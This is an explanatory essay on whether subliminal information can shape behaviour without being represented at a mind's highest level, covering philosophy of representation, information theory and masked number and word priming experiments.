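# Subconscious processing and the highest level of a system: can information shape behaviour without being represented there?

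## What does the proposal claim?

Unconscious processing, commonly called subconscious processing, affects a person's behaviour or brain activity although the person cannot report experiencing its content. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1880s, and they still disagree about how much of it there is and what explains it. One explanation is that the mind is organised in levels, and people can report only what the highest level represents. On this account, information at lower levels can affect behaviour without ever being represented at the highest level, so the person cannot report it.

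In one laboratory example, people watch numbers appear on a screen and press one button if the number is larger than 5 and another if it is smaller. Just before each number, another one appears for a few hundredths of a second, between patterns of meaningless symbols that make it very hard to see. People say they didn't see this hidden number. Yet *The neural bases of subliminal priming* (Dehaene, 2003) reports that they answered 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden and visible numbers called for the same button than when they called for different ones. For example, people answer a visible 6 sooner after a hidden 9 than after a hidden 1.

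Applied to the hidden number, the explanation consists of three claims:

1. The information affects behaviour.
2. The highest level does not represent it.
3. Report and deliberate control draw only on the highest level.

The 24-millisecond effect supports the first claim and leaves the other two open. Someone could accept the effect and still hold that the hidden number reached the highest level, where people forgot it at once or felt too unsure to mention it. The third claim, which refers to "deliberate control", also covers more than whether people report the information. Dienes and Seth, in *Consciousness*, describe a test in which an advert flashes one of two brand names and viewers must pick the name that did not appear. A viewer who consciously saw the name can avoid it, but one who took it in unconsciously may feel drawn to it without knowing there is an impulse to resist.

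### Levels, report and consciousness

A hierarchy here is an ordering of processing stages in which later stages build on the output of earlier ones. The usual example is vision, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex at V1, an area at the back of the head. Dehaene traces the stages that follow when someone reads a number. Nearby visual areas respond to marks of a certain shape at a certain place on the retina. Areas further forward, on the underside of the brain, respond to the same letter whether or not it is a capital, then to the same letters in a different place, then to whole words. An area in the parietal lobe, towards the top of the head, responds in the same way to TWO and 2, so it apparently responds to the quantity itself. Motor cortex prepares the movement of the hand.

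Feedforward signals run from lower areas to higher ones. Feedback signals run from higher areas to lower ones, so the two areas change each other's activity and can sustain it. Because of feedback, an area low in the hierarchy can still be active after areas far above it have responded.

A report is any deliberate sign, such as speaking or pressing a key marked "seen", by which a person conveys what they perceive or think. Being able to report something is part of what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness. His *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* quotes Block's definition, on which a state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. The content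 only has to be ready for use, so a person who sees a cup on the table and never mentions it still has access to the cup.

The three claims concern access. They would still be true if people turned out to have some fleeting experience of the hidden number, as long as they could not use that experience for report or control. Whether such experience is possible is disputed, and experimenters mostly proceed without settling the question. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement by 32 researchers with differing theories of consciousness. It defines conscious processing, for the purposes of an experiment, as having an experience of the relevant content that one could report if asked.

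### Four readings of "the highest level"

The phrase "highest level" has at least four readings, and a finding can refute the proposal on one reading without affecting it on another.

"Highest level" can mean the last stage between stimulus and response. Unreported information should then leave traces in early visual areas and none near the motor stages. But Dehaene and Lionel Naccache found that the hidden numbers briefly activated the motor cortex for the hand that would have given the correct response, which counts against this reading.

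The highest level could instead be the most abstract stage, whose states describe the scene in the most general terms, as the quantity two is more general than the numeral "2" or the word "two". Riddle and Schooler (2024), in *Hierarchical consciousness*, place unified consciousness at the top of roughly this sort of hierarchy. If they are right about where reports come from, unreported information should consist of particulars such as shapes and positions, and a hidden word should have no effect that depends on its meaning. How late a stage comes doesn't matter here. A motor area that moves the left hand comes late in the sequence, but it codes nothing as general as a quantity.

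Global workspace theory suggests a third reading, on which the top is the stage that many processes share. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processors whose outputs compete for entry to a common workspace, and that the winning output is sent to all the others and becomes conscious. Unreported information could then be very abstract and travel far through the brain without reaching the top, provided that only a few processes could use it. Dienes and Seth give the example of a five-year-old who uses nouns and verbs correctly. In some sense she has abstract knowledge of which words are which, but she could not hop on her left leg for a noun and on her right for a verb, because she can use that knowledge only for language. The proposal would fail on this reading if people could put unreported information to any new use an experimenter devised.

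Finally, the highest level may be the stage that represents the system's own states. Higher-order theories take this view, which Dienes and Seth explain using blindsight. Some people with damage to V1 insist that they are blind in part of the visual field, yet when an experimenter makes them guess whether an X or an O is there, they can be right very often. Some state in them must have the content "the shape is X". According to a higher-order theory, they lack a further state with the content "I am seeing that the shape is X". The second of the three claims then means that the top does not represent the person's seeing of the X, although a representation of the X itself could be available almost anywhere else in the system. This version in principle allows flexible use of unreported information, which would refute the proposal if the top were a shared workspace. The relevant evidence is whether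 people can tell seeing from guessing, for example whether they are more confident when they are right.

In a healthy brain these stages may often occur together. Dienes and Seth point out that information in a workspace would normally also be available to whatever mechanism produces higher-order states, so the two theories will agree about most cases. The informative cases are those where they differ. For example, if content entered the workspace but something blocked it from the higher-order mechanism, it would be conscious according to workspace theory but unconscious according to higher-order theory.

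### The charge of circularity

If the highest level is instead defined as whatever part of the mind supplies what a person can report, then the hidden number's absence from that level is true by definition. It means only that the person cannot report the number, and no experiment could have shown otherwise. The proposal's only other claim is that the number affected behaviour, which everyone in the discussion could have granted at the start.

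Schlicht's *A methodological dilemma for investigating consciousness empirically* raises a similar problem for the search for neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest sets of brain processes sufficient for a given percept. Researchers have to decide beforehand how consciousness relates to cognitive access, and that decision shapes which correlations their experiments can show.

The solution is to identify the highest level by some criterion other than report, and then check whether report depends on it. The proposal fails if unreported information turns up at that level, or if people report something that the level does not represent. Failures of the first kind do happen. Several studies had found that activity in the fusiform region, on the underside of the brain, closely follows what people consciously see, so it is a reasonable candidate for the top of the visual hierarchy. But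 masked words that people could not report also changed the response of part of this region, and Dehaene concluded that activity there is not sufficient for report. Anyone who had named that region as the highest level would have been wrong, and it is a strength of the proposal that evidence can count against it in this way.

How far researchers can identify the highest level without relying on report depends on what "highest" means. If it refers to the order in which areas respond, they can measure that with recording equipment. If it refers to how abstract a stage is, they can test whether the stage treats TWO and 2 alike. A stage shared by several processes is harder to identify without report, because report is one of those processes, but an experimenter can leave it out and test whether the other uses of the information appear and disappear together. The self-representing stage is the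 hardest to separate from report, because most of the evidence that people represent their own seeing comes from what they say about it, and a confidence rating is also a report.

### From Helmholtz to the present dispute

Physiologists had proposed that unreported processes shape perception before anyone tested the idea with hidden stimuli. In the 1860s, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the mind arrives at what it perceives by "unconscious inferences" from sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes at length his example of touching grains of sand on a table. A person who touches the table with two fingers and feels a grain under each perceives two grains. If the person presses the two fingers together with a single grain between them, the same two nerves may deliver the same sensations, but the person perceives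 one grain because the fingers are in a different position.

In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, Helmholtz explained in what sense such inferences are unconscious. The new sensation acts as the minor premise of an argument, and the major premise is a rule learned from past experience. The person need never have put this rule into words, and has long forgotten the individual experiences that produced it. Helmholtz compared this to a native language, which people understand without knowing which examples they learned it from. By then he had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference", because Schopenhauer and his followers had given the same name to an idea he thought "completely obscure and unjustified".

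Helmholtz also described a kind of unnoticed double vision that is easy to confuse with an unconscious inference. In *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, Patton (2018) translates a passage in which he remarks that people see most objects double, namely all those much nearer or farther than the one they are looking at, and are amazed when they first notice. They could have noticed at any time. By the definition Stockart and colleagues use, content that a person could report if asked does not count as unconscious, however long it goes unnoticed.

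The first well-known experiment came from the United States. Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow wanted to test a doctrine of the psychologists of their day, that people cannot tell two sensations apart at all unless the stimuli differ by more than a certain ratio. For *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), they took turns as subject, holding one finger against an adapted post-office scale. The operator slightly increased the pressure and then reduced it, or did the reverse, depending on the colour of a card drawn from a shuffled pack. The subject named the order and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all.

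If the doctrine had been true, answers below the threshold should have been right half the time. Peirce rated his confidence 0 on 706 of 1,125 trials and was right on 62 per cent of those 706. In a series with the same weights, Jastrow rated his confidence 0 on 1,123 of 1,975 trials and was right on 70 per cent of those 1,123. With much lighter weights, he rated nearly every judgment 0 and still got about two thirds of those right.

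These answers count somewhat against the third claim. Naming the order of the pressures is a deliberate act, and here it drew on a difference the subject had not noticed. A defender of the proposal can reply that a guess is not a report of what one perceives, because the guesser decides to answer but does not control what sways the answer. The subject may also have felt something faint and discounted it. Peirce and Jastrow leaned towards this view, writing that a rating of 0 meant only that the observer noticed no preference when attending as closely as he conveniently could.

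*New methods, old questions* (2025), a review of research on unconscious perception, traces the dispute over whether it exists back to Boris Sidis, who found in 1898 that people could identify letters and digits which they said were only a blur. The psychologist Charles Eriksen argued in 1960 that when people say they saw nothing, this may reflect how much evidence they require before claiming to have seen something, rather than what they experienced. Researchers then began to require that people do no better than chance when guessing the hidden stimulus, a standard that some celebrated results did not meet. Some philosophers and psychologists now hold that the burden of proof lies with anyone who believes in unconscious perception. Stockart and colleagues report that, among those who do believe in it, some extend it to working memory and executive control, while others confine it to overlearned,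 reflex-like responses.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two different things. Sometimes the person does not perceive the stimulus, and sometimes they perceive it clearly but do not notice its effect on them. Stockart and colleagues call the second kind "implicit" processing and exclude it from their definition. Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues (2026), in *From Subliminality, to the Unconscious Mind*, likewise complain that psychologists wrongly equate subliminal perception with unconscious responses to things in plain view. Helmholtz's inferences are of the second kind, since the person feels the sand but is unaware of the rule.

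Peirce and Jastrow came across both in one experiment. Each pack held 25 cards, 12 of one colour and 13 of the other. In a footnote, they admit that in the later series with Jastrow, the subject had unconsciously got into the habit of counting the two orders and answering accordingly. The count, as well as the pressure, may therefore have contributed to some of his correct answers. He had perceived every earlier trial but hadn't noticed that those trials were influencing his answers.

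In the three-claim proposal, the content that is supposed to be missing from the highest level differs between the two cases. When a person fails to see a hidden 9, the missing content is "there was a 9". When a person sees the 9 but does not realise that it sped up the next response, the highest level represents the 9, and the missing content is "the 9 made me faster". It is reasonable to look for the first content at a lower level, because something in the brain has to distinguish a 9 from a 1 if the two are to have different effects. The same reasoning does not apply to the second content, because the 9 can speed up a response without any state, at any level, representing it as doing so.

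## When is information represented, and when does it only have an effect?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because the rival's play did follow this policy, and an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that, although the program contained explicit representations, nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

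In *Inexplicit Information*, Robert Cummins (1986) asked what such a remark could describe. He first set aside an easy answer, that it describes a state the system builds while running, even though the programmer never wrote it in. A program might contain only a rule to adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, the running system will construct the goal "deploy the queen", so a state with that content will exist. Cummins was interested in systems where no such state ever exists. He used the term inexplicit information for information that helps to explain what a system does although no state in the system has it as its content. Such information can be false, as "the queen should come out early" often is.

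### Information that no state has as its content

Inexplicit information can depend on the order in which a system does things. Cummins imagines a system that looks for faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitor check, it has the information that the power supply is working, because it could not have got there otherwise. Nothing in its memory needs to have the content "the power supply is OK".

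The chess program's early queen moves could have a similar cause. Suppose the program considers moves with its lowest-rated pieces first, and considers queen moves only if it finds no acceptable move among the others. This should delay queen moves. But suppose the programmer designed the scoring for the middle and end of the game, where aggressive moves deserve a high score. Few opening moves are aggressive, so few score well, and the program turns to the queen much too soon.

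Part of the information can also lie in the surroundings. Cummins describes directions from your house to his that mention only left and right turns and the number of intersections and houses to pass. You could reach his house by following them, but you could not work out where it is just by reading them. If Cummins also wrote directions to Paul's house, you could not tell whether he and Paul live in the same place without following both sets, on the ground or on a detailed map. In the chess version, the program uses a weak set of tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents respond to them in similar ways, and the program can then protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. The tactics don't concern the queen, and Cummins remarks that the goal of getting her out is really the opponent's.

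A system can also execute a rule that it does not represent. Cummins compares a novice and an expert faced with an appliance that won't start. The novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infers that checking the plug would be a good idea. The expert has the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug" and doesn't need to infer anything. That rule might be stored in the expert's memory, where it could serve as a premise in reasoning and evidence could count against it. Or the expert might by now just be built to check the plug when an appliance fails. In that case, Cummins argues, the rule is no more available to the expert than "if pulled, stretch" is to a rubber band. Similarly, a chess program can execute the instruction to deploy the queen early without representing it. A copy of the instruction may be on the computer's disk, but it is read only by the software that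 runs the program, not by the chess player itself.

Helmholtz's unconscious inferences can be understood in two ways. When a person feels a single grain of sand between two fingers, their memory may contain a state that represents the learned rule. Alternatively, experience may have changed the connections in the brain so that the sensations now lead to the perception of one grain, without any state that represents the rule. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, finds the second arrangement in neural networks, which are models made of many simple linked units. The strengths of the links embody general knowledge and steer each pattern of activity towards the next, but that knowledge never appears as a pattern itself. The same two possibilities exist when people learn to sort strings of letters by a rule they cannot state.

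If no state represents the rule, people may fail to report it simply because they have no representation of it to report. This explanation does not depend on levels. The proposal would be right that the highest level does not represent the rule, but no other level would represent it either.

### Usable by what?

Even when a state has the right content, the system may have to do a lot of computation before it can use that content. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), describes computation as a process that makes implicit information explicit. The phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refers to the number 5, but most people have to calculate before they can use it to count out five eggs, whereas they can use the numeral "5" immediately. In Kirsh's account, a representation encodes information more explicitly the less computation a creature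 needs to extract it. Explicitness therefore depends on the creature, and for someone who has memorised the powers of 5, the phrase is nearly as explicit as the numeral. Kirsh also holds that if recovering information would take a prohibitive amount of computation, the system need not represent it at all, even implicitly.

Kirsh also proposed a stricter test, on which information is explicit only if the system can read it in constant time, meaning within a limit that does not grow with the size of the problem. Hadley (1995), in *The "explicit-implicit" distinction*, objected that this would disqualify virtually every sentence of natural language, because a listener has to work out how the words fit together, which presumably takes longer when there are more of them. Kirsh can accept this result for a sentence like "Police police police police police", which is grammatical but which most people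 cannot readily understand. It is much odder to deny that "the cat is asleep" explicitly says that the cat is asleep. Hadley's objection is therefore a good one against a sharp cut-off, but it is weaker against the idea that explicitness comes in degrees, since short, plain sentences can then count as close to fully explicit.

Steiner has a different objection, which matters more for hidden stimuli. He thinks information confined to one specialised process is explicit when a distinct brain state carries it and it changes what the person does. It would not count as explicit if the system had to be able to use explicit information easily and in many ways. On his definition, a system explicitly represents a content at a given moment if a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content is active at that moment. The structure can share neurons with others, provided no two contents have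 exactly the same active neurons. A representation can therefore exist in a system without being a representation for the system as a whole. For example, he says the contents at work in priming, where one stimulus changes how people process a later one, are probably explicitly represented although the person does not explicitly know them.

*Explicitness with psychological ground* takes a position between the two. It keeps a requirement about structure but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. Much of the disagreement also disappears once we specify which process is supposed to use the information. When a hidden 9 prepares the hand for the "larger than 5" button, whatever prepares the hand can use "larger than 5" immediately, but whatever produces speech apparently cannot. The same state can be explicit for one process and inexplicit for another. The proposal concerns only whether the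 highest level can use the information.

Kirsh lists several possible reasons why people cannot put some of their knowledge into words:

- The knowledge may be in a part of the system that does not communicate directly with the parts responsible for language.
- Turning it into words may take more processing than the person can do in a reasonable time.
- Its format may make it depend on other representations that are inaccessible at the moment.

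These obstacles would have different consequences in an experiment. If the obstacle is processing time, more time or practice should help, but neither would make up for a missing connection. A missing connection also doesn't have to mean that one part is higher than the other, since two processes at the same level may fail to communicate. Information whose format depends on other representations could reach the highest level and still be of no use there.

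Failing to put something into words is also weaker evidence of unconscious processing than it seems. Kirsh notes that people may need to show a dance step or point to the source of a sound because no description would do, and that some can recall a telephone number only with the phone in their hand. Showing and pointing are deliberate signs, so they count as reports. An experimenter who accepts only verbal answers may classify something as unconscious when the person could have reported it another way.

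### From "nine" to "I see a nine"

The highest level might represent only part of what happened when the hidden 9 appeared, rather than all or none of it. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, divided a piece of knowledge into parts and asked which parts a system can represent explicitly on their own. They call a fact explicit if the system has an internal state whose function is to indicate that fact. This requires at least two possible states, one for when the fact holds and another for when it does not or is undecided. They call anything else that must be true for the explicit part to count as knowledge implicit.

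For a hidden 9, the parts build up roughly like this:

1. A property: "nine".
2. An individual that has the property: "that flash was a nine".
3. A fact about the real world at a particular time: "it is a fact that a nine flashed just now".
4. The person's own attitude to the fact: "I see that a nine flashed just now".

Dienes and Perner illustrate the start of the list with a game described by the philosopher Peter Strawson, in which a player calls out only "cat" or "dog" when an animal appears. The word "cat" conveys that this particular animal is a cat, but only to someone who can see which animal the player is looking at. The player's words distinguish cats from dogs but not one cat from another.

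They argue that each item on the list requires all those above it. A person deciding which of two animals is a cat must be able to classify each as a cat or not, and so must represent the property of being a cat. To separate fact from pretence, a child using a banana as a telephone has to represent "this is a telephone" and mark it as untrue. People must be able to judge that something is a fact before they can judge that they know it.

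The commentator Barber offered a counterexample to this order. In his version of the game, several individuals are in view, one is highlighted at each turn, and the player names that one. The player explicitly identifies the individual, while the property of being highlighted stays implicit. *Deconstructing RTK* (Perner and Dienes, 1999) replies that this seems to work only for properties like highlighting, which bring the individual to the player's attention. It still holds that the player needs some explicit property to pick out an individual. The order is therefore better supported for ordinary properties, such as being a nine, than as a rule without exceptions.

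Dienes and Perner apply their list to words flashed too briefly to see. They suggest that after "butter" is flashed this way, a person represents the property of being the word "butter" without representing that any particular flash was that word. This is enough to make the person more likely to mention butter when naming milk products, but not to answer the question "Which word was just flashed?", because the person has no representation of a word having flashed. Telling people to guess improves their answers, since they can then say whatever comes to mind first.

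If they are right, the highest level may contain more than the proposal's critics and defenders usually assume. Perner and Dienes mention that information about a property might reach higher brain regions without the information tying it to a particular event. In that case, finding a code for "nine" in the highest region would not show that the highest level represented "there was a nine".

Information can also be implicit because of how a concept is built. Calling someone a bachelor conveys that he is unmarried without stating it. Perner and Dienes cite an experiment in which people learned to recognise members of a category such as "red and triangular". People who had learned with full attention could still pick out triangles as possible members when shown shapes without colours. People who had learned while distracted were rather poor at this. They had apparently acquired the combination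 as a single unit, so "triangular" affected their judgments of complete examples but was not available to them separately.

In *Fishing with the wrong nets*, Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) rejected the theory, partly on the grounds that it leaves implicit knowledge with no causal role. Perner and Dienes guess that this objection rests on the difficulty of seeing how something could affect behaviour without affecting any internal state. They give two answers. First, implicit knowledge always has an explicit part, and that part has effects. Someone who can only distinguish "cat" from "lion" will still smile at a cat and run from a lion. Second, the implicit part also has a causal role, but outside the head. A particular cat caused the "cat" state, and the smile is appropriate only because that cat is there.

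The reply succeeds for the hidden 9, where an explicit "nine" could produce the effect. It is less convincing for a rule that a system executes without representing it. Such a rule acts through the structure of the brain, so it has no obvious place in a distinction between explicit internal states and implicit external circumstances. Perner and Dienes could exclude it, because they require knowledge to involve at least some explicit representation, and Cummins agrees that such rules are not knowledge. But he insists that they explain what a system does, and the proposal has to cover whatever shapes behaviour, whether or not it counts as knowledge.

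### A small system with nothing at the top

A simple numerical example shows that the proposal is coherent and what it requires. Let S be a stimulus that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, representing, for example, whether a hidden number is smaller or larger than 5. A low-level state copies S correctly on 75 per cent of trials and wrongly on the rest. The behaviour, B, follows the low-level copy. The highest level, T, stays in the same state on every trial.

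Mutual information measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. To calculate it, one compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often the pair would occur if the two variables were unrelated:

I(S;B) = Σ p(s,b) × log₂ [ p(s,b) / ( p(s) × p(b) ) ]

In this system, the two pairs in which behaviour matches the stimulus each have a probability of 0.375, and the two pairs in which it does not match each have a probability of 0.125. If S and B were unrelated, all four pairs would have a probability of 0.25. Therefore:

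I(S;B) = 2 × 0.375 × log₂ 1.5 + 2 × 0.125 × log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits

That is a small amount of information, but an observer who saw only the behaviour could name the stimulus correctly on three trials out of four. Observing T would reveal nothing about the stimulus, because T never changes, so I(S;T) is 0. If reports depend only on T, they will be no better than chance. All three claims of the proposal are true of this system.

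Now suppose instead that S could affect B only by way of T, so that someone who already knew T would learn nothing more about B by finding out S. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then applies:

I(S;B) ≤ I(S;T)

In other words, later stages can lose information about the stimulus but cannot create any. To prove it, one adds up the information that T and B jointly carry about S in two different orders, where the vertical bar means "given that we already know":

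I(S;T) + I(S;B | T) = I(S;B) + I(S;T | B)

The assumption makes the second term on the left zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(S;B) cannot be larger than I(S;T). In the small system, I(S;B) is 0.19 bits and I(S;T) is 0, so the assumption is false there and the information reaches behaviour by a route that bypasses the top.

This argument works even if the top level carries some information about the stimulus. If T matched the stimulus on 60 per cent of trials, it would carry about 0.03 bits, too little to account for 0.19. However, finding plenty of information at the top does not show that the behaviour depended on it. T could match the stimulus on 90 per cent of trials while the behaviour came entirely from the low-level copy.

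When T varies from trial to trial, the assumption is also stricter than "every route runs through the top". A coin toss inside the system might decide whether T copies the stimulus S or reverses it, while the process that produces the behaviour also receives the result of the toss and undoes any reversal. T alone would then match S half the time, so it would carry no information about S. Yet behaviour would match S every time, even though S affects behaviour only through T. An experimenter would find the information about S only by examining T and the coin toss together. This is an extreme version of Kirsh's third possibility, a format that is useless without some other representation. It cannot occur in the original system, where T never changes and so can't transmit anything.

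A recording of brain activity is a noisy and partial copy of that activity, so by the same inequality it can contain less information about the stimulus than the activity does, but never more. Even if a recording of the highest level shows no trace of a hidden number, the number may have left a trace there that the equipment missed.

### When the top carries information it does not represent

In priming experiments, the highest level probably changes, because people are making a deliberate decision about a visible number, called the target. A hidden number, called the prime, may speed up or slow down that decision.

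Suppose the decision comes early on 60 per cent of trials when the prime and the target require the same button, and on 40 per cent when they require different ones, with both kinds of trial equally common. The timing of the decision carries about 0.03 bits about whether the two agreed. Someone who knew that the target was 6 and that the decision came early could guess slightly better than chance that the prime was also larger than 5. The highest level therefore carries some information about the prime, although its only content may be "6 is larger than 5".

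When Cummins's fault-finder reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, an engineer who knows how the system works can infer that the power supply is fine, but the system contains no state whose function is to indicate this. Likewise, the function of an early decision is to settle which button to press. It would become a sign of the prime only if something in the person used it as one. For example, a person might learn to think, "That one felt easy, so the hidden number probably agreed with it."

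The proposal's second claim therefore has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that the highest level carries no information about the prime. This is false whenever a prime changes the timing of a decision made there. The weak version, that the highest level does not represent the prime, could still be true in such cases, but it is harder to test. If a researcher can work out the prime from activity at the highest level, that shows the information is present. To show that the level represents the prime, the researcher would also need evidence that the system uses that activity to stand for the prime.

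The weak version also does not support the bypass argument. If a prime delays a decision at the highest level, which in turn delays a key press, the whole effect passes through that level. The effect therefore needs no separate lower route, even though the highest level never represented the prime.

### Four cases to keep apart

When information affects behaviour and the person does not report it, there are four possibilities:

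| Where the content is | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| No state represents it | "The power supply is OK" in Cummins's fault-finder | The system's rules and surroundings explain the behaviour without any state that has this content |
| Only lower levels represent it | The low-level copy in the numerical example | A lower state indicates the content and guides behaviour, while nothing at the top does so |
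| The top carries it but cannot use it as content | A decision that comes early because of a prime | A researcher can infer the content from the top, but the person cannot use it to answer or choose |
| The top represents it | A hidden number that the person saw and immediately forgot, or felt too unsure to mention | The person can use it deliberately, or reports it when asked sooner or encouraged to say more |

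The proposal most plainly describes content that only lower levels represent. Visual signals that guide the hand towards an object, but that the person cannot report, may be an example. A rule that someone has learned but cannot put into words may be another, or it may be something that no state represents. With a hidden number, it is mainly hard to tell the other three cases apart, because they can all produce the same faster key press and the same report of "I didn't see anything".

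A single event can also fall under more than one case, since each row applies to only one content. If Dienes and Perner are right about hidden words, the highest level might represent "butter" while no level represents "the word that just flashed was butter". Showing that "butter" was represented at the highest level would then not explain why the person cannot say which word appeared.

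## Do priming experiments show influence without awareness?

When a hidden number speeds up a key press, information about the number may have stayed at lower levels, or it may have reached the highest level without leaving the person anything to report. Psychologists mostly use masked priming to find out which, showing a hidden prime just before a visible target. They compare how much the prime affects responses to the target with how well people can identify the prime. If the prime affects behaviour more than people's answers about it would suggest, some of the information seems to have bypassed whatever people draw on to report what they saw.

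### One trial of number priming

The best-known version comes from Dehaene, Naccache and Le Clec'H (1998), in *Imaging unconscious semantic priming*. A mask of random letters appears for 71 milliseconds, then the prime for 43, another mask for 71, and the target for 200. Primes and targets are 1, 4, 6 or 9, written as digits or as words. A trial is congruent if the prime and target are on the same side of 5, and incongruent otherwise.

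In the indirect task, people decide as quickly as they can whether the target is larger or smaller than 5, and the experimenter measures how much faster they are on congruent trials. In the direct task, people know about the prime and answer a question about it without time pressure. Researchers usually score the direct task with d', which measures how well someone's answers distinguish two kinds of stimulus, regardless of any bias towards one answer. Pure guessing gives a d' of 0. Without such bias, 55 per cent correct corresponds to a d' of about 0.25, 60 per cent to about 0.5, and 69 per cent to 1.

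For decades, if the direct score was close to 0 and the difference in reaction times was statistically reliable, researchers usually concluded that people had processed the prime unconsciously.

### Marcel's hidden words

In 1983, the psychologist Anthony Marcel published experiments in which a hidden word had almost the full effect of a visible one. Orchard, whose thesis began as an attempt to replicate the experiments, describes the procedure. Marcel showed either a word or a blank card to one eye for 10 milliseconds, and then a patterned mask to the other eye for 20 milliseconds. At first the mask came 100 milliseconds after the word began. Marcel shortened this gap until the person could tell a word from a blank card no more than 60 per cent of the time. He then kept the gap fixed for 126 trials, in each of which the person decided whether a visible string of letters was a real word.

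People recognise a word faster after a related one, for example "nurse" after "doctor". In Marcel's experiment, a related word sped up recognition by 62 milliseconds when people could see it and by 56 milliseconds when masking kept them from seeing it. He concluded that masking leaves the processing of a word intact and disrupts only the processes that produce an experience of it. His conclusion is close to the three-claim proposal, because the word's meaning would be active at one level and missing from another.

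The conclusion depends on people being unable to detect the words, and Marcel's test of that was weak. He set each person's gap using a final block of five trials, in which they had to get no more than three right. Someone who could detect the word 80 per cent of the time would score that badly in about a quarter of such blocks. When Orchard tried the procedure, one person met the criterion after 40 trials but could name the hidden word at the same setting after 100. The word became clear suddenly rather than gradually.

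Other laboratories had mixed results. Fowler and colleagues found the same pattern in 1981, but the masked words sped up responses by only 29 milliseconds, and the effect disappeared when the target came 200 milliseconds after the prime instead of two seconds. Carr and colleagues found no such priming when people read the target aloud. Fowler's group also undermined another of Marcel's experiments, in which people guessed which of two words was more like a hidden one. When the group left out the hidden words and asked people which option "had more words like it", people chose the "correct" answers in much the same pattern.

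*Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, a later study of masked words, made the effect easy to reproduce by forcing people to respond within a narrow time window. But in that study the target had to follow within about 100 milliseconds of the prime, and the hidden pair had no detectable effect on the next trial. These results are hard to reconcile with Marcel's gap of two seconds, and harder still with the replication that succeeded at two seconds and failed at 200 milliseconds. Marcel's figure of 56 milliseconds is therefore a poor guide to how much a hidden word can influence a response.

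### Hidden numbers, and what they trigger

The number experiments have replicated much better. The 24-millisecond effect in the 1998 study came from 12 people who completed 512 trials each. In the direct tests, six other people judged whether a prime was present, with a d' of 0.3, and another seven judged whether it was a number or random letters, with a d' of 0.2. The team had chosen 43 milliseconds because it was the longest duration at which neither score differed significantly from 0.

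Neither test measured whether people could tell if the prime was larger or smaller than 5, the information that supposedly affected reaction times. Lionel Naccache and Stanislas Dehaene corrected this in 2001 by having people make the same judgement about the prime as about the target. They ran two experiments with eighteen people in each, and priming was reliable in both. In the first, d' for judging the primes directly was 0.6, or roughly 62 per cent correct, so people could classify many of them. In the second, d' was 0.01, which is almost exactly chance.

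The 2001 experiments also tested whether the hidden numbers were processed for meaning. In the 1998 study, the same four numbers were used as primes and targets. After repeatedly pressing the right-hand button for a visible 9, a person might have linked its shape directly to that hand. A hidden 9 could then prepare the movement without the brain registering that 9 is a large number. Naccache and Dehaene therefore added the primes 2, 3, 7 and 8, which never appeared as targets. These also sped up responses on congruent trials. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) took the results as evidence that masked numbers reach both the stages that code quantity and those that prepare the response.

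Wilfried Kunde and colleagues offered another explanation in 2003. They argued that when people hear the instructions, they prepare a response to each stimulus they expect, and a hidden prime triggers that response if it matches one of those stimuli. Someone who sees targets ranging from 1 to 9 would also prepare for 7 and 8, even if neither appears as a target. When Kunde's group used only 3, 4, 6 and 7 as targets, primes outside that range had no reliable effect, even though 9 is as clearly larger than 5 as 7 is.

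If Kunde is right, people use the meaning of the numbers while consciously preparing for the task, and the prime then only has to match a shape. That would fit a version of the proposal in which unreported information stays at fairly concrete levels. Marcel's word task isolates meaning better and is less open to this explanation, because related and unrelated targets are both real words and so require the same button. However, its results were less dependable.

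### Why a reliable effect can contain little information

Whatever the primes activate, the usual argument for unconscious processing contains a statistical mistake. Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness?*, explain it using birth weights. Newborn boys are on average about 100 grams heavier than newborn girls. That is only about a quarter of the typical variation among babies of the same sex, which makes d' 0.25. Someone who knew a baby's weight and had to guess its sex would therefore be right only 55 per cent of the time:

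Accuracy for one baby = Φ(d' / 2) = Φ(0.125) ≈ 0.55

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that falls below a given value. Now suppose a researcher weighs 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls and compares the averages. Individual variation mostly cancels out, and the difference becomes unmistakable:

Difference in standard errors = d' × √(n / 2) = 0.25 × √1500 ≈ 9.7

A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and a difference of two standard errors is usually enough for statistical significance. Both calculations use the same weights, so the second adds no information about any individual baby. Weighing more babies would make the averages more certain, but the guesses would stay at 55 per cent.

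In the direct task, each answer about a prime is scored as right or wrong. Researchers calculate the congruency effect by comparing averages over thousands of reaction times, so even a small difference can be highly significant. A direct score of 54 per cent and a highly significant effect of 24 milliseconds can therefore come from equally poor information about the prime.

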